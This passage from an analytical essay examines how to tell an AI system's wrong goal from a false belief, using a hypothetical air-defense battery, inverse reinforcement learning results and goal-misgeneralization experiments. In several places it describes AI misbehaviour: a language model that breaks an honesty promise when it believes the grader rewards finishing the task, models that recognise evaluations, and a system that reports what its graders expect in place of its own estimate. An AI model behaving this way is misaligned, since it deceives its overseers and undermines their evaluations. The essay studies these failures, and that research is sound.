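Neither definition distinguishes a false belief from a wrong goal. Suppose a data link reports that an aircraft is friendly, but the system gives the aircraft's silence so much weight that it still estimates "hostile". It would intercept the aircraft as purposefully as a system whose goal was to destroy silent aircraft, and brief tuning might well correct this behavior. If it did, the error would count as goal misgeneralization under both definitions. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as whether the system still fires once its estimate changes to "friendly".

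The definitions also require different knowledge. An observer can compare agents with devices without looking inside the system, but wreckage alone isn't enough evidence. The observer needs a record of how the battery chose and followed its targets over enough engagements to take an average, and must know which side each aircraft was on to score those engagements. The list of candidate rewards must also include "destroy silent aircraft", because the calculation considers only the goals on the list.

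The brief-tuning test requires a working copy of the system as it was on the day of the shoot-down, a record of what its sensors received, and examples of silent friendly aircraft to tune it with. The army that owns the system might have all three, but a journalist or an enemy analyst almost certainly would not.

### Whether an image classifier can have a wrong goal

Many target recognizers are classifiers, which take in an image and return a label. Developers usually train them by supervised learning, on examples that already carry the right label. Langosco and colleagues say that capability failures and wrong goals are hard to separate in such systems. In reinforcement learning, an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its model of how the environment works, and its goal corresponds to a reward. A classifier only returns a label, so it has no sequence of actions for a goal to explain.

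Shah and colleagues apply the term "goal misgeneralization" to classifiers. One of their examples is a classifier that researchers deliberately trained on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. It then labeled animals as wolves if there was snow in the picture and as huskies if there was none. Shah and colleagues say the classifier can be interpreted as having the goal of detecting snow.

In this sense, a classifier's "goal" is just the feature it bases its labels on. The classifier does nothing to find snow, whereas a weapon whose goal was to destroy silent aircraft might move to where it could reach more of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* similarly distinguishes learning a shortcut for choosing outputs, which is the usual problem in supervised learning, from learning a shortcut *reward*.

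The term is still useful for classifiers if it helps predict which repair will work, and there is some evidence that it does. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to tell land birds from water birds. In one version of the training data, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. The network was then tested on all four combinations of bird and background, and its accuracy on the worst one was 38.4%. On a plain gray background, its worst accuracy was 94%. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but the background often overrode this.

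The repair retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the features the network has already computed into a label. The retraining used a small set of pictures in which the background didn't predict the bird, and it greatly improved accuracy on the hardest combinations of bird and background. This is very close to the brief tuning that Shah and colleagues have in mind, so under their definition the network had a wrong goal.

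The same repair worked less well on a harder problem. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half, and the network was supposed to identify the vehicle. When each digit always appeared with the same vehicle in training, the network relied entirely on the digit, and its worst accuracy on mismatched images was 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues could not distinguish cars from trucks with high accuracy using the features the network had learned. Both networks followed the wrong feature, but this one also seems to have lacked the skill it needed, so its error is a capability failure under the brief-tuning definition.

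The air-defense system could resemble either network. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), earlier experiments found that networks learn the harder, intended feature as long as the misleading one isn't perfectly correlated with the right answer. In the air-defense trials the correlation was perfect, and a missing reply is much easier to detect than a suspicious flight path. The bird network learned the intended feature despite a perfect correlation, but earlier training on a large collection of ordinary photographs had given it a head start. Some networks without that training also learned the intended feature, but on easier pairs of images than the digits and vehicles.

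The examples used for tuning matter too. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) found that last-layer retraining works mainly because the new examples are better balanced than the old ones. When the new examples had the same imbalance as the training data, retraining did not help. Tuning the air-defense system on more of its old trials would therefore not show whether it can recognize silent friendly aircraft.

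Radar target recognizers have a similar problem with backgrounds. Much of the research uses MSTAR, a set of radar images of vehicles that the US military released in the late 1990s. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that networks with accuracy above 99% on the standard benchmark can also classify patches of background that contain no target better than chance. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which removing the background reduced a recognizer's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and hiding only the vehicle reduced it to 27%.

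The 27% figure is evidence against the idea that this recognizer's goal was to identify backgrounds. If it had learned only which background went with which vehicle, hiding the vehicle should have made little difference. It seems to have needed both the vehicle and the background. Images with a part removed are also unlike anything in its training, which may account for some of the drop. On these figures, the recognizer wasn't clearly good at any other task, so saying it had the wrong goal adds little to saying it was unreliable.

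A recognizer is also usually only one part of a weapon. Suppose it labels silent aircraft "hostile", and separate software fires at anything with that label. Taken alone, the recognizer has the wrong goal in the sense Shah and colleagues use for classifiers, but the weapon as a whole has the right goal and misidentifies the aircraft. The claim that "the system" had a wrong goal is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether "the system" is the recognizer or the whole weapon.

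### When a wrong goal brings a lack of skill

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* objects more generally that in real settings a wrong goal may often come with a capability failure, as with the tumor classifier that detected rulers. To the extent that the two failures occur together, the review argues, systems with badly wrong goals are unlikely to be deployed, presumably because people would notice how poorly they perform.

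Goal misgeneralization differs from capability failure in that the system already has the skill and is using it for something else. A low score on the intended task can't separate the two, because both produce one. The bird network scored 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background, which looks like incompetence, but it could recognize the birds once the background was removed. Retraining its last layer was enough to correct the failure, without teaching it to recognize birds again.

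This response doesn't work for the network that followed the digits. That network could score perfectly in training without learning to tell cars from trucks, so it apparently never learned to do it well. The wrong goal helped cause the lack of skill, so the objection is correct that the categories overlap. The same thing could have happened in the air-defense trials, where checking for a reply always gave the right answer and the system didn't need to learn anything from flight paths.

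Lack of skill can also lead to wrong goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. An agent that lacks the skill to make this estimate well will pursue targets it should have rejected, so better estimates reduce both kinds of failure.

The overlap makes some cases hard to classify, but an engineer still needs to know whether a little retraining would bring out a skill the system already has or whether the system must learn it from scratch.

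Hadshar's review adds that people can observe only what a system does, so the known examples show at most that systems *behave* as if they had the wrong goal. It also suggests that this may not matter, because a capable system that behaves this way is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside it. That argument is reasonable for deciding whether to keep using a weapon, but less helpful for repairing one, since a false belief can produce the same behavior.

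The argument about deployment is even weaker for military systems. Testing keeps a system with a wrong goal out of service only if it includes conditions where that goal leads to bad results, and the air-defense trials included no such conditions.

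## What behavior can reveal in principle

An investigator who reaches the air-defense battery after the shoot-down has to infer what the system was pursuing from what it did. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning* because it looks for the reward that explains a behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behavior.

Some of the ambiguity in inferring a system's reward from its behavior is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes an agent's behavior. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Similarly, an air-defense system that gains ten points for shooting down a hostile aircraft and loses ten for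 a friendly one acts just like a system that gains and loses one point, and repairing it never requires knowing which of the two rewards it has.

A reward that is the same for every outcome makes all behavior equally good, so it fits whatever the system does, and no experiment can exclude it. Amin and Singh set it aside because people who study an agent usually make the mild assumption that its behavior has some purpose.

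### Situations that separate two goals

A more serious obstacle is that quite different rewards may fit all the behavior observed so far. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest route to a square marked *x*. The agent may be rewarded only for reaching *x*, or it may also get a small reward at another square, *y*, and pass through *y* whenever that adds no steps. The observed routes are the same either way.

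Moving the walls can create *diagnostic situations*, in which the two explanations predict different behavior. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that *y* does give a reward. In another, the agent goes to *y* instead of *x* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, which also shows roughly how large each reward is.

An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few of them to measure how much an agent values each outcome. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the experimenter first has the agent choose between outcomes in pairs and keeps the winner of each pair, which finds the best of eight outcomes in three rounds. Keeping the losers instead finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds after each round. Each round halves the uncertainty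 about an outcome's value to the agent, so seven rounds narrow it to less than 1% of the range between worst and best. The experimenter can test every outcome in the same round.

Real experimenters have less freedom. When Amin and Singh could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards of up to 10, the best method using a single maze made errors in its reward estimates, and its largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points. They also prove that when an experimenter can try several mazes, it is nearly optimal to always pick the maze guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards.

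It is easy to invent a situation that would show which goal a competent air-defense system has. The battery has one missile left and two aircraft in range, a friendly one that does not reply and a hostile one that replies with a copied code. A competent system fires at the hostile aircraft if it has the intended goal and at the friendly one if it has the proxy goal.

But Amin and Singh assume throughout that the agent is competent, meaning that it takes the best possible action for its reward. A system that has the intended goal but falsely believes that silent aircraft are hostile would also fire its last missile at the friendly aircraft.

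### When nobody knows how competent the system is

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this harder case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in human preferences, but their main theorem applies to anything that acts.

They split behavior into two parts. The reward, *R*, is what the system is pursuing. The *planner*, *p*, is whatever turns a reward into actions, including all its mistakes and false beliefs. Together they produce a *policy*, π, which is a complete rule for what the system does in every situation:

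p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that the observer already knows the system's whole policy. The observer can predict every action the system will ever take, so watching it longer adds nothing. They ask whether the observer can work out *p* and *R* from that policy.

Their first theorem shows that behavior alone cannot rule out any reward. For any policy π and any reward R, some planner outputs π when given R. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that outputs π for every reward. Then p(R) = π.

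This may feel like cheating, since such a planner never uses the reward. The obvious response is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. They construct three "degenerate" pairs, which look like this for a battery that fires at every silent aircraft:

- The reward is zero for everything, and the planner fires at silent aircraft regardless of the reward.
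- The reward is one point for doing exactly what the policy does in each situation, and the planner takes whichever action pays most at that moment.
- The reward is *minus* one point for doing what the policy does, and the planner takes whichever action pays least.

The measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair of planner and reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy in one short step, so the program for any pair that fits the policy can't be much shorter than the program for the policy itself. The program for a degenerate pair adds only a few lines to the one for the policy, so its length is close to the minimum.

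The true pair also has a counterpart with the opposite goal. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R), so both pairs produce the same behavior. For example, a battery that tries to destroy hostile aircraft behaves exactly like one that tries to protect them but always chooses the worst way of doing so. Reversing both signs takes almost no extra code, so simplicity gives no basis for choosing between the two.

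The argument needs a "reasonable" programming language, because program length depends on the language and someone could rig one to make the true pair very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Their reason is that human biases take a great deal of detail to describe. A battery's errors may be much simpler, so its true pair could be nearly as short as the degenerate ones. Even then, the twin would be about as short as the true pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

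### Two explanations of the same engagements

The air-defense example does not require a planner as unusual as one that ignores its reward. Suppose holding fire has zero reward and the system fires whenever the expected reward for firing is positive.

A competent planner with the proxy goal correctly detects whether an aircraft has replied. It gains one point for destroying a silent aircraft and loses one for destroying an aircraft that replied.

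A defective planner with the intended goal gains one point for destroying a hostile aircraft and loses one for destroying a friendly one. If it estimates the probability that an aircraft is hostile as *q*, its expected reward for firing is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1.

It wrongly sets *q* at 0.95 for every silent aircraft and 0.05 for every aircraft that replies, regardless of other evidence.

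| Aircraft | Expected reward for firing: competent planner, proxy goal | Expected reward for firing: defective planner, intended goal | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, silent | +1 | +0.9 | Fire |
| Friendly, replies | −1 | −0.9 | Hold fire |
| Friendly, silent | +1 | +0.9 | Fire |
| Hostile, replies with a copied code | −1 | −0.9 | Hold fire |

The two systems act the same in every row, so a thousand more engagements of these four kinds would not tell them apart. The battery with one missile left wouldn't either, because both systems fire at the silent friendly aircraft.

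*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists three reasons why a system with a given goal may fall short of it: its training stopped too early, it has to balance several goals, or it learned in an environment slightly different from the real one. The work still treats such a system as having the goal if its behavior stays close to the best possible. That seems reasonable for the air-defense trials, where the defective planner made no mistakes. In a war where most silent aircraft are friendly, the planner's behavior is far from the best possible, so under the same rule it would no longer count as having the intended goal, although nothing inside it has changed.

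### Assumptions an engineer could defend

People judge each other's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", beyond a preference for simpler explanations, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Their theorem rules out inferring a goal from behavior without any assumptions, but it doesn't rule out inferring one with assumptions that someone can defend.

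What behavior can reveal depends largely on what the observer already knows. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that anyone watching an animal can start from a short list of likely drives: feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. For a language model, the obvious candidate is reducing its training error, which is too abstract to be much use.

A weapon is probably easier to assess than a language model, because its job is narrow and its developer has the scoring code and the trial records. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and it must contain a proxy for the intended goal. An engineer can search the trial records for such proxies. Silence would be one candidate, and a direction of approach used only by the aircraft playing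 the enemy might be another. The paper also predicts that learned proxies will be easier to learn than the intended goal, which is consistent with silence being a proxy.

But the trial records show only how the system behaved, not which planner and reward produced the behavior. The twin that tries to protect hostile aircraft and always fails would have had a perfect score. To exclude it, the engineer must assume that the planner doesn't systematically choose the worst action. If the software explicitly ranks the possible actions and picks the top one, the engineer can cite that step as support, but a single network that turns radar data directly into a decision to launch may have no such step.

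The engineer can also use a system's physical limits to rule out explanations. For example, a battery without a camera can't have reacted to the markings on a wing.

Some of these assumptions still hold in wartime, because the scoring code, the training data and the design are the same after the shoot-down as before it. Assumptions about equipment are weaker, because a blast may have damaged an antenna, or jamming may have blocked a data link listed in the design documents. The assumption that the skill measured in the trials carried over to combat is the weakest, and it is also the one an engineer most needs to tell a false belief from a wrong goal.

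An engineer might instead assume that the system's mistakes are random, as the comparison of agents with devices does. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that consistent mistakes mislead methods that assume random ones. A planner that gives silence too much weight makes the same mistake every time, so it looks like a planner with a different goal.

### What competence would buy

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about a system's actions in new environments from its behavior in training. They assume the system is competent, in that it has an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effect of every action in the training environment, and it always picks the action with the best expected result.

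Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, and only two of them naturally have a certain blood pressure. Then a new drug gives everyone that blood pressure. The training data don't show how the other three types respond to treatment at that blood pressure, so the AI's model could predict almost any response for them. The paper gives two models that agree on all the training data. Under one, the first treatment helps 20% of patients and the second helps 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI would choose opposite treatments depending on which model it had learned, and an observer could not tell which one from its past behavior.

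If the observer has also seen the system act competently under other conditions, fewer internal models fit its behavior, and the observer may be able to rule out some actions. Amin and Singh found something similar with their walls.

The most important result for war is that an observer who knows only that some feature of the world has changed, and not how, cannot rule out any action, however much data there is from before the change. An engineer who knows that the war has changed which aircraft fall silent, but not how, is in roughly that position. Partial knowledge of the new conditions, such as how many aircraft are now silent, can help but may not be enough. In the medical example, knowing the new share of patients with the blood pressure in question still left both treatments possible.

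Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues a proxy. Without an assumption about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, the observer can't predict anything about the system's behavior in new conditions. If a good result by the intended measure is also a good result by the proxy at least 90% of the time, the observer can again put some limits on what the system might do, though they are looser than before.

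Analysts sometimes adopt a default when the evidence is inconclusive. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents with AI systems, had to decide whether an agent that deleted the wrong files was pursuing a different objective or had misunderstood the user. It describes the boundary as "inherently blurred" and instructs its classifier to assume mundane error when uncertain. This sensibly avoids inflating a count of scheming, but applying the same default to a single shoot-down would produce a verdict of "capability failure" without any evidence of one. According to the study, the default is likely to become less plausible as systems grow more capable.

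### The information test

A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann suggests a better approach. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two explanations. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

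In a footnote, they mention that one could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. When she knows she is winning, she calls if she wants the money and folds if she wants Bob to have it. Her choice then reveals her goal, because the observer knows what she believes.

The equivalent test for the air-defense system is to give it clear information that a silent aircraft is friendly and see whether the system still fires. The information should come from a source other than the transponder, such as a data link. If the transponder started replying, a system with the proxy goal would also hold fire, because the aircraft would no longer be silent.

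If the error comes from a false belief, the information should correct it. Suppose the message lowers the system's estimated probability that the aircraft is hostile from 0.95 to 0.01. The expected reward for firing falls from 0.9 to 2 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.98, so the system holds fire. A system with the proxy goal still fires, because the aircraft is still silent and destroying it still earns a point.

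| System | No message | Data link reports "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal, false belief, able to use the message | Fire | Hold fire |
| Intended goal, false belief, unable to use the message | Fire | Fire |
| Proxy goal | Fire | Fire |

The middle row is the problem, because a system that can't use the message keeps its estimate at 0.95 and fires, exactly as a system with the proxy goal would. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with a soccer referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. When the linesmen correctly report that a player was onside, the referee disregards them and disallows the goal. The referee wants to make the right call and has the information needed to do so, but another accurate report from the same linesmen would change nothing. A battery could easily end up like this if, during the trials, its data link never provided any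 information beyond what the transponder reply already gave.

Before running the test, then, someone has to show that the system can act on such messages. One check uses a task in which both goals favor the same response. The battery has one missile and sees two silent tracks, and the data link reports that one of them is a false echo. A system that can use the message will fire at the other track under either goal. Passing this check shows that the system can use some messages from the link, but not that it can use a message about which side an aircraft is on. A closer check would need a task in which an aircraft's side matters under both goals, and there may be no such task for a system trained only to fire or hold fire.

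The result "hold fire" is more informative, but it can also mislead. Many weapons could have separate software that blocks any launch at an aircraft listed as friendly. If the message added the aircraft to that list, the software would block the launch regardless of what goal the system had learned.

### The test on language models

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this test run on language models. It examines whether models do what their developers intend or what they believe the grader rewards. The grader is the software that scores them in training. As long as it rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically.

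The researchers changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards by training them further on thousands of invented documents on the subject, such as memos and news articles. They required the change to alter only that belief, to affect what the model does and not just what it can recite, and to bring the two possible goals into conflict.

The researchers saw the need for the last requirement when their first attempt failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favored a certain style of code. The model adopted that style because it reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law. Information about one authority had changed its beliefs about another. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wanted one thing and the developers or users wanted the opposite, and the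 other learned the reverse.

They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. Nobody has a comparable set of air-defense systems with known goals, but a developer could build one. Without it, there is little reason to trust the result of an information test on a new system.

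The main test used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did.

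In the early version, both sets of documents had the side effect of making the model break its promise less often. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. They also found that capable models sometimes recognize such a setup as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote its code in the style users preferred, apparently because it took the grader's stated preference for a trap. A planning tool built on a language model might also recognize a test, though a system that only fires or holds fire is unlikely to.

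The air-defense version of the contrast uses the two situations missing from the trials. In one, a silent aircraft arrives with a message that it is friendly, and in the other, an aircraft that replies arrives with a message that it is hostile. A system that has the intended goal and uses the messages fires only at the aircraft that replied. Any other result could mean either that the system has the proxy goal or that it isn't using the messages.

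### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Friedl and colleagues prove that excellent performance in training is not enough to remove doubt about a system's goal.

A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under every set of conditions used in training. The air-defense trials meet this definition because they never included an aircraft that required different actions under the intended goal and the proxy goal.

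Two goals *diverge substantially* if, under some possible conditions, every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly on the first. A war in which most silent aircraft are friendly would be an example of such conditions. The definition sets no threshold for "very badly", and it requires the conditions only to be possible, not likely.

Suppose the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, and the training method may produce any system that performs perfectly in training. Then the method may produce a system that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof uses a system that pursues the other goal perfectly in all conditions, which in the air-defense case means always destroying silent aircraft. This system gets a perfect score in the trials because they are ambiguous, so the training method may produce it. But it does very badly in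 some other conditions because the goals diverge.

This is a different kind of limit from the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. Friedl and colleagues consider only fully capable systems, which rules out a defective planner from the start, but the goal is still uncertain. A developer can resolve this uncertainty with more varied trials, at least between these two goals, whereas no number of trials removes Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity between a planner and a reward.

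Friedl and colleagues assume a training method that, as far as the developers know, could produce either system, but they don't say how likely the bad one is. If proxies are usually easier to learn than intended goals, the risk could be large.

Their result also suggests that a system trained to report its beliefs may not report them accurately. Suppose the developer also trained the battery to state which side each aircraft was on, and the officers who graded its answers were always right in the trials. Friedl and colleagues show that such training may still produce a system that gives the answer its graders would consider correct, instead of the answer its own information best supports. The two answers never differed in the trials. In the war, an officer who assumes that silent aircraft are hostile would mark "hostile" as correct, and the battery might report "hostile" even if its own estimate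 was "friendly". An investigator who found that report in the log could then mistake a wrong goal for a false belief.

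## Laboratory experiments that separated the two

Researchers have produced goal misgeneralization many times, mostly in simple video games where they control the training and know the right answer. The best of these experiments clearly distinguish a system that has lost its skills from one that uses them to pursue the wrong goal, but they are weaker at distinguishing a wrong goal from a false belief.

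### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a video game, the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

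The researchers measured capability failure by how often the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and goal misgeneralization by how often it reached the end of the new levels without getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and raising that percentage reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it had probably been hitting coins by accident. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were.

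In training, the agent reached the end wall whenever it moved far enough right, so running to the end fits both the goal of reaching the wall and the goal of moving right. No number of ordinary levels could have ruled out the wall as the goal, so Langosco and colleagues made it permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

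One part of the agent's network chose the moves, while another, called the critic, estimated the reward still to come and guided the first part's training. The critic had learned a different proxy. In a sample of 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. When the agent ran through the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall but the agent kept going, so anyone who had read only the critic's output would have misidentified the agent's goal.

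### Whether the agent recognized the coin

An agent that runs past a coin may have the wrong goal, or it may never have learned to recognize coins, because it could succeed in training without doing so. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found evidence for the second explanation while testing a remedy in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let a CoinRun agent ask for help whenever it was unsure which move to make. A second agent, trained on randomly placed coins, then chose the move.

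Help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked for it at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when unsure, probably because some of the random requests came early enough to help.

To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. One controller, which received the raw image of the game, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the first agent's internal summary of the image, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and its requests tended to come near ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does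 not represent the coin.

If they are right, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization may be partly a capability failure. Under the brief-tuning definition, whether it is depends on how much extra training the agent would need to recognize coins. The evidence is mixed, because the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

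The mentor experiment also casts doubt on plans to have a weapon refer uncertain cases to a human operator. An air-defense system that has learned to fire at silent aircraft may not treat a silent friendly one as uncertain, and, like the CoinRun agent, it might request help only after making the mistake.

### Mazes, colors and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. Training with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner helped only gradually as the region grew, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

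In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, but correct behavior if they wanted it to reach yellow objects.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) retested this result with more than 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the original software shrank each image before the agent received it. Shrinking made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. Some apparent preferences for yellow may therefore have been failures to see the line.

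The researchers redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, and the first agent they trained still preferred the gem. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set each network's starting values and training levels. Most preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

This is likely because the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would go to a green line, while one that used the red channel would go to the yellow gem. The channel an agent used seems to have depended on its random seed. The agents' goals were probably closer to "go to whatever shows up in this channel" than to what a person would call a preference for color over shape.

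Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill separately from preference by counting the steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent typically took about four steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. They found that agents with opposite preferences could be equally skilled, and that some agents lost their skill when the line was blue.

Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of the original result. They trained 108 agents in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. They then fitted a single score for each object to some of an agent's choices. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage that rewarded a different object. Brown and Young used one network design and one random seed per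 agent, so the order of preferences may not carry over to other systems. The finding that the agents had fairly stable preferences seems better supported.

These results suggest that two versions of a weapon trained from different random seeds may pass the same trials and then fire at different aircraft. Retraining a version that has the wrong goal may also leave some of that goal in place.

The third founding experiment used keys and chests. The agent scored by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how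 many it was carrying. In those games it seems to have had both a wrong goal and a perception error.

### The partner that went the wrong way

The clearest contrast comes from the agent that followed a partner around colored spheres. The same trained agent got stuck when its view was flipped but competently followed a partner that went the wrong way. Shah and colleagues tested each type of partner in 100 runs, in simulated worlds 32 meters square with five spheres. An agent that had lost its skills would be very unlikely to follow a moving partner past obstacles in run after run.

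Other researchers had built this agent to learn from those around it, and Shah and colleagues say its failure was found "in the wild". The reward depended only on the agent's own visits to the spheres. Training also included a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

The agent's record of its past rewards could in principle have revealed the mistake, but the agent may not have been able to use that record. In training, the partner had always been right, so the agent may never have learned what a penalty meant while it was following a partner. An agent with the intended goal and a fixed false belief that its partner knew the order would have behaved the same way.

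### Training that searches for the missing case

Randomizing the coin's position during training fixed the problem in CoinRun, but the researchers could do this only because they knew which variation was missing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a training method that can find such variations without researchers specifying them in advance.

Ordinary training maximizes the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the proxy and the intended goal conflict in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly then averages within α of the best possible score. If α is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce such an agent.

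The alternative method uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score on it. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent with a proxy goal has high regret where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so the adversary gives it more and more of those levels. Ideally, training brings the agent's regret to at most ε on any set of levels. Its average score in use is then also within ε of the best possible, however the mix of levels changes. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't observe everything relevant about its situation, which is normal for an air-defense system.

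The researchers compared the methods in three maze games. In two of them, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization unless the goals conflicted in at least about 10% of training levels. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent it. In one of the harder games, all the regret-based methods prevented it at 1%. The strongest method, which calculated regret exactly, performed well in every game even when only one level in 100,000 contained a conflict. Exact regret is rarely available in practice, and one method that used estimates instead did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

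To check whether the low scores came from incompetence, the researchers also scored the agents on the proxy goal. Ordinarily trained agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the proxy, and they still did well on familiar levels.

The method needs a simulator that can produce the decisive case and score it correctly. The adversary can find the case of a broken friendly transponder only if the software behind the air-defense trials can simulate one. It might then find the case even if no developer thought to test it, which is an advantage over a checklist.

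### Robot arms

Recent experiments have found similar errors in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. These systems build on large models trained on images and text, so they are far more complex than a maze agent.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes a model that was told to pick up tomato sauce but made the movements for picking up butter, its original task in that scene. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed the requested bottle of salad dressing, and the robot arm grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movement as before.

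Grasping at air is hard to classify. The arm could still make the movement, but it is hard to name a goal the movement served. "In this scene, make this movement" is a fixed rule, so in the comparison of agents with devices, the arm would probably be better described as a device.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case on a real robot arm. In training, each of two instructions always came with its own camera position. When the researchers gave the second instruction with the camera in the first instruction's position, the arm carried out the first instruction. It succeeded at the requested task in only 20% of such mismatched tests. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75% and the arm stopped choosing its task by camera position.

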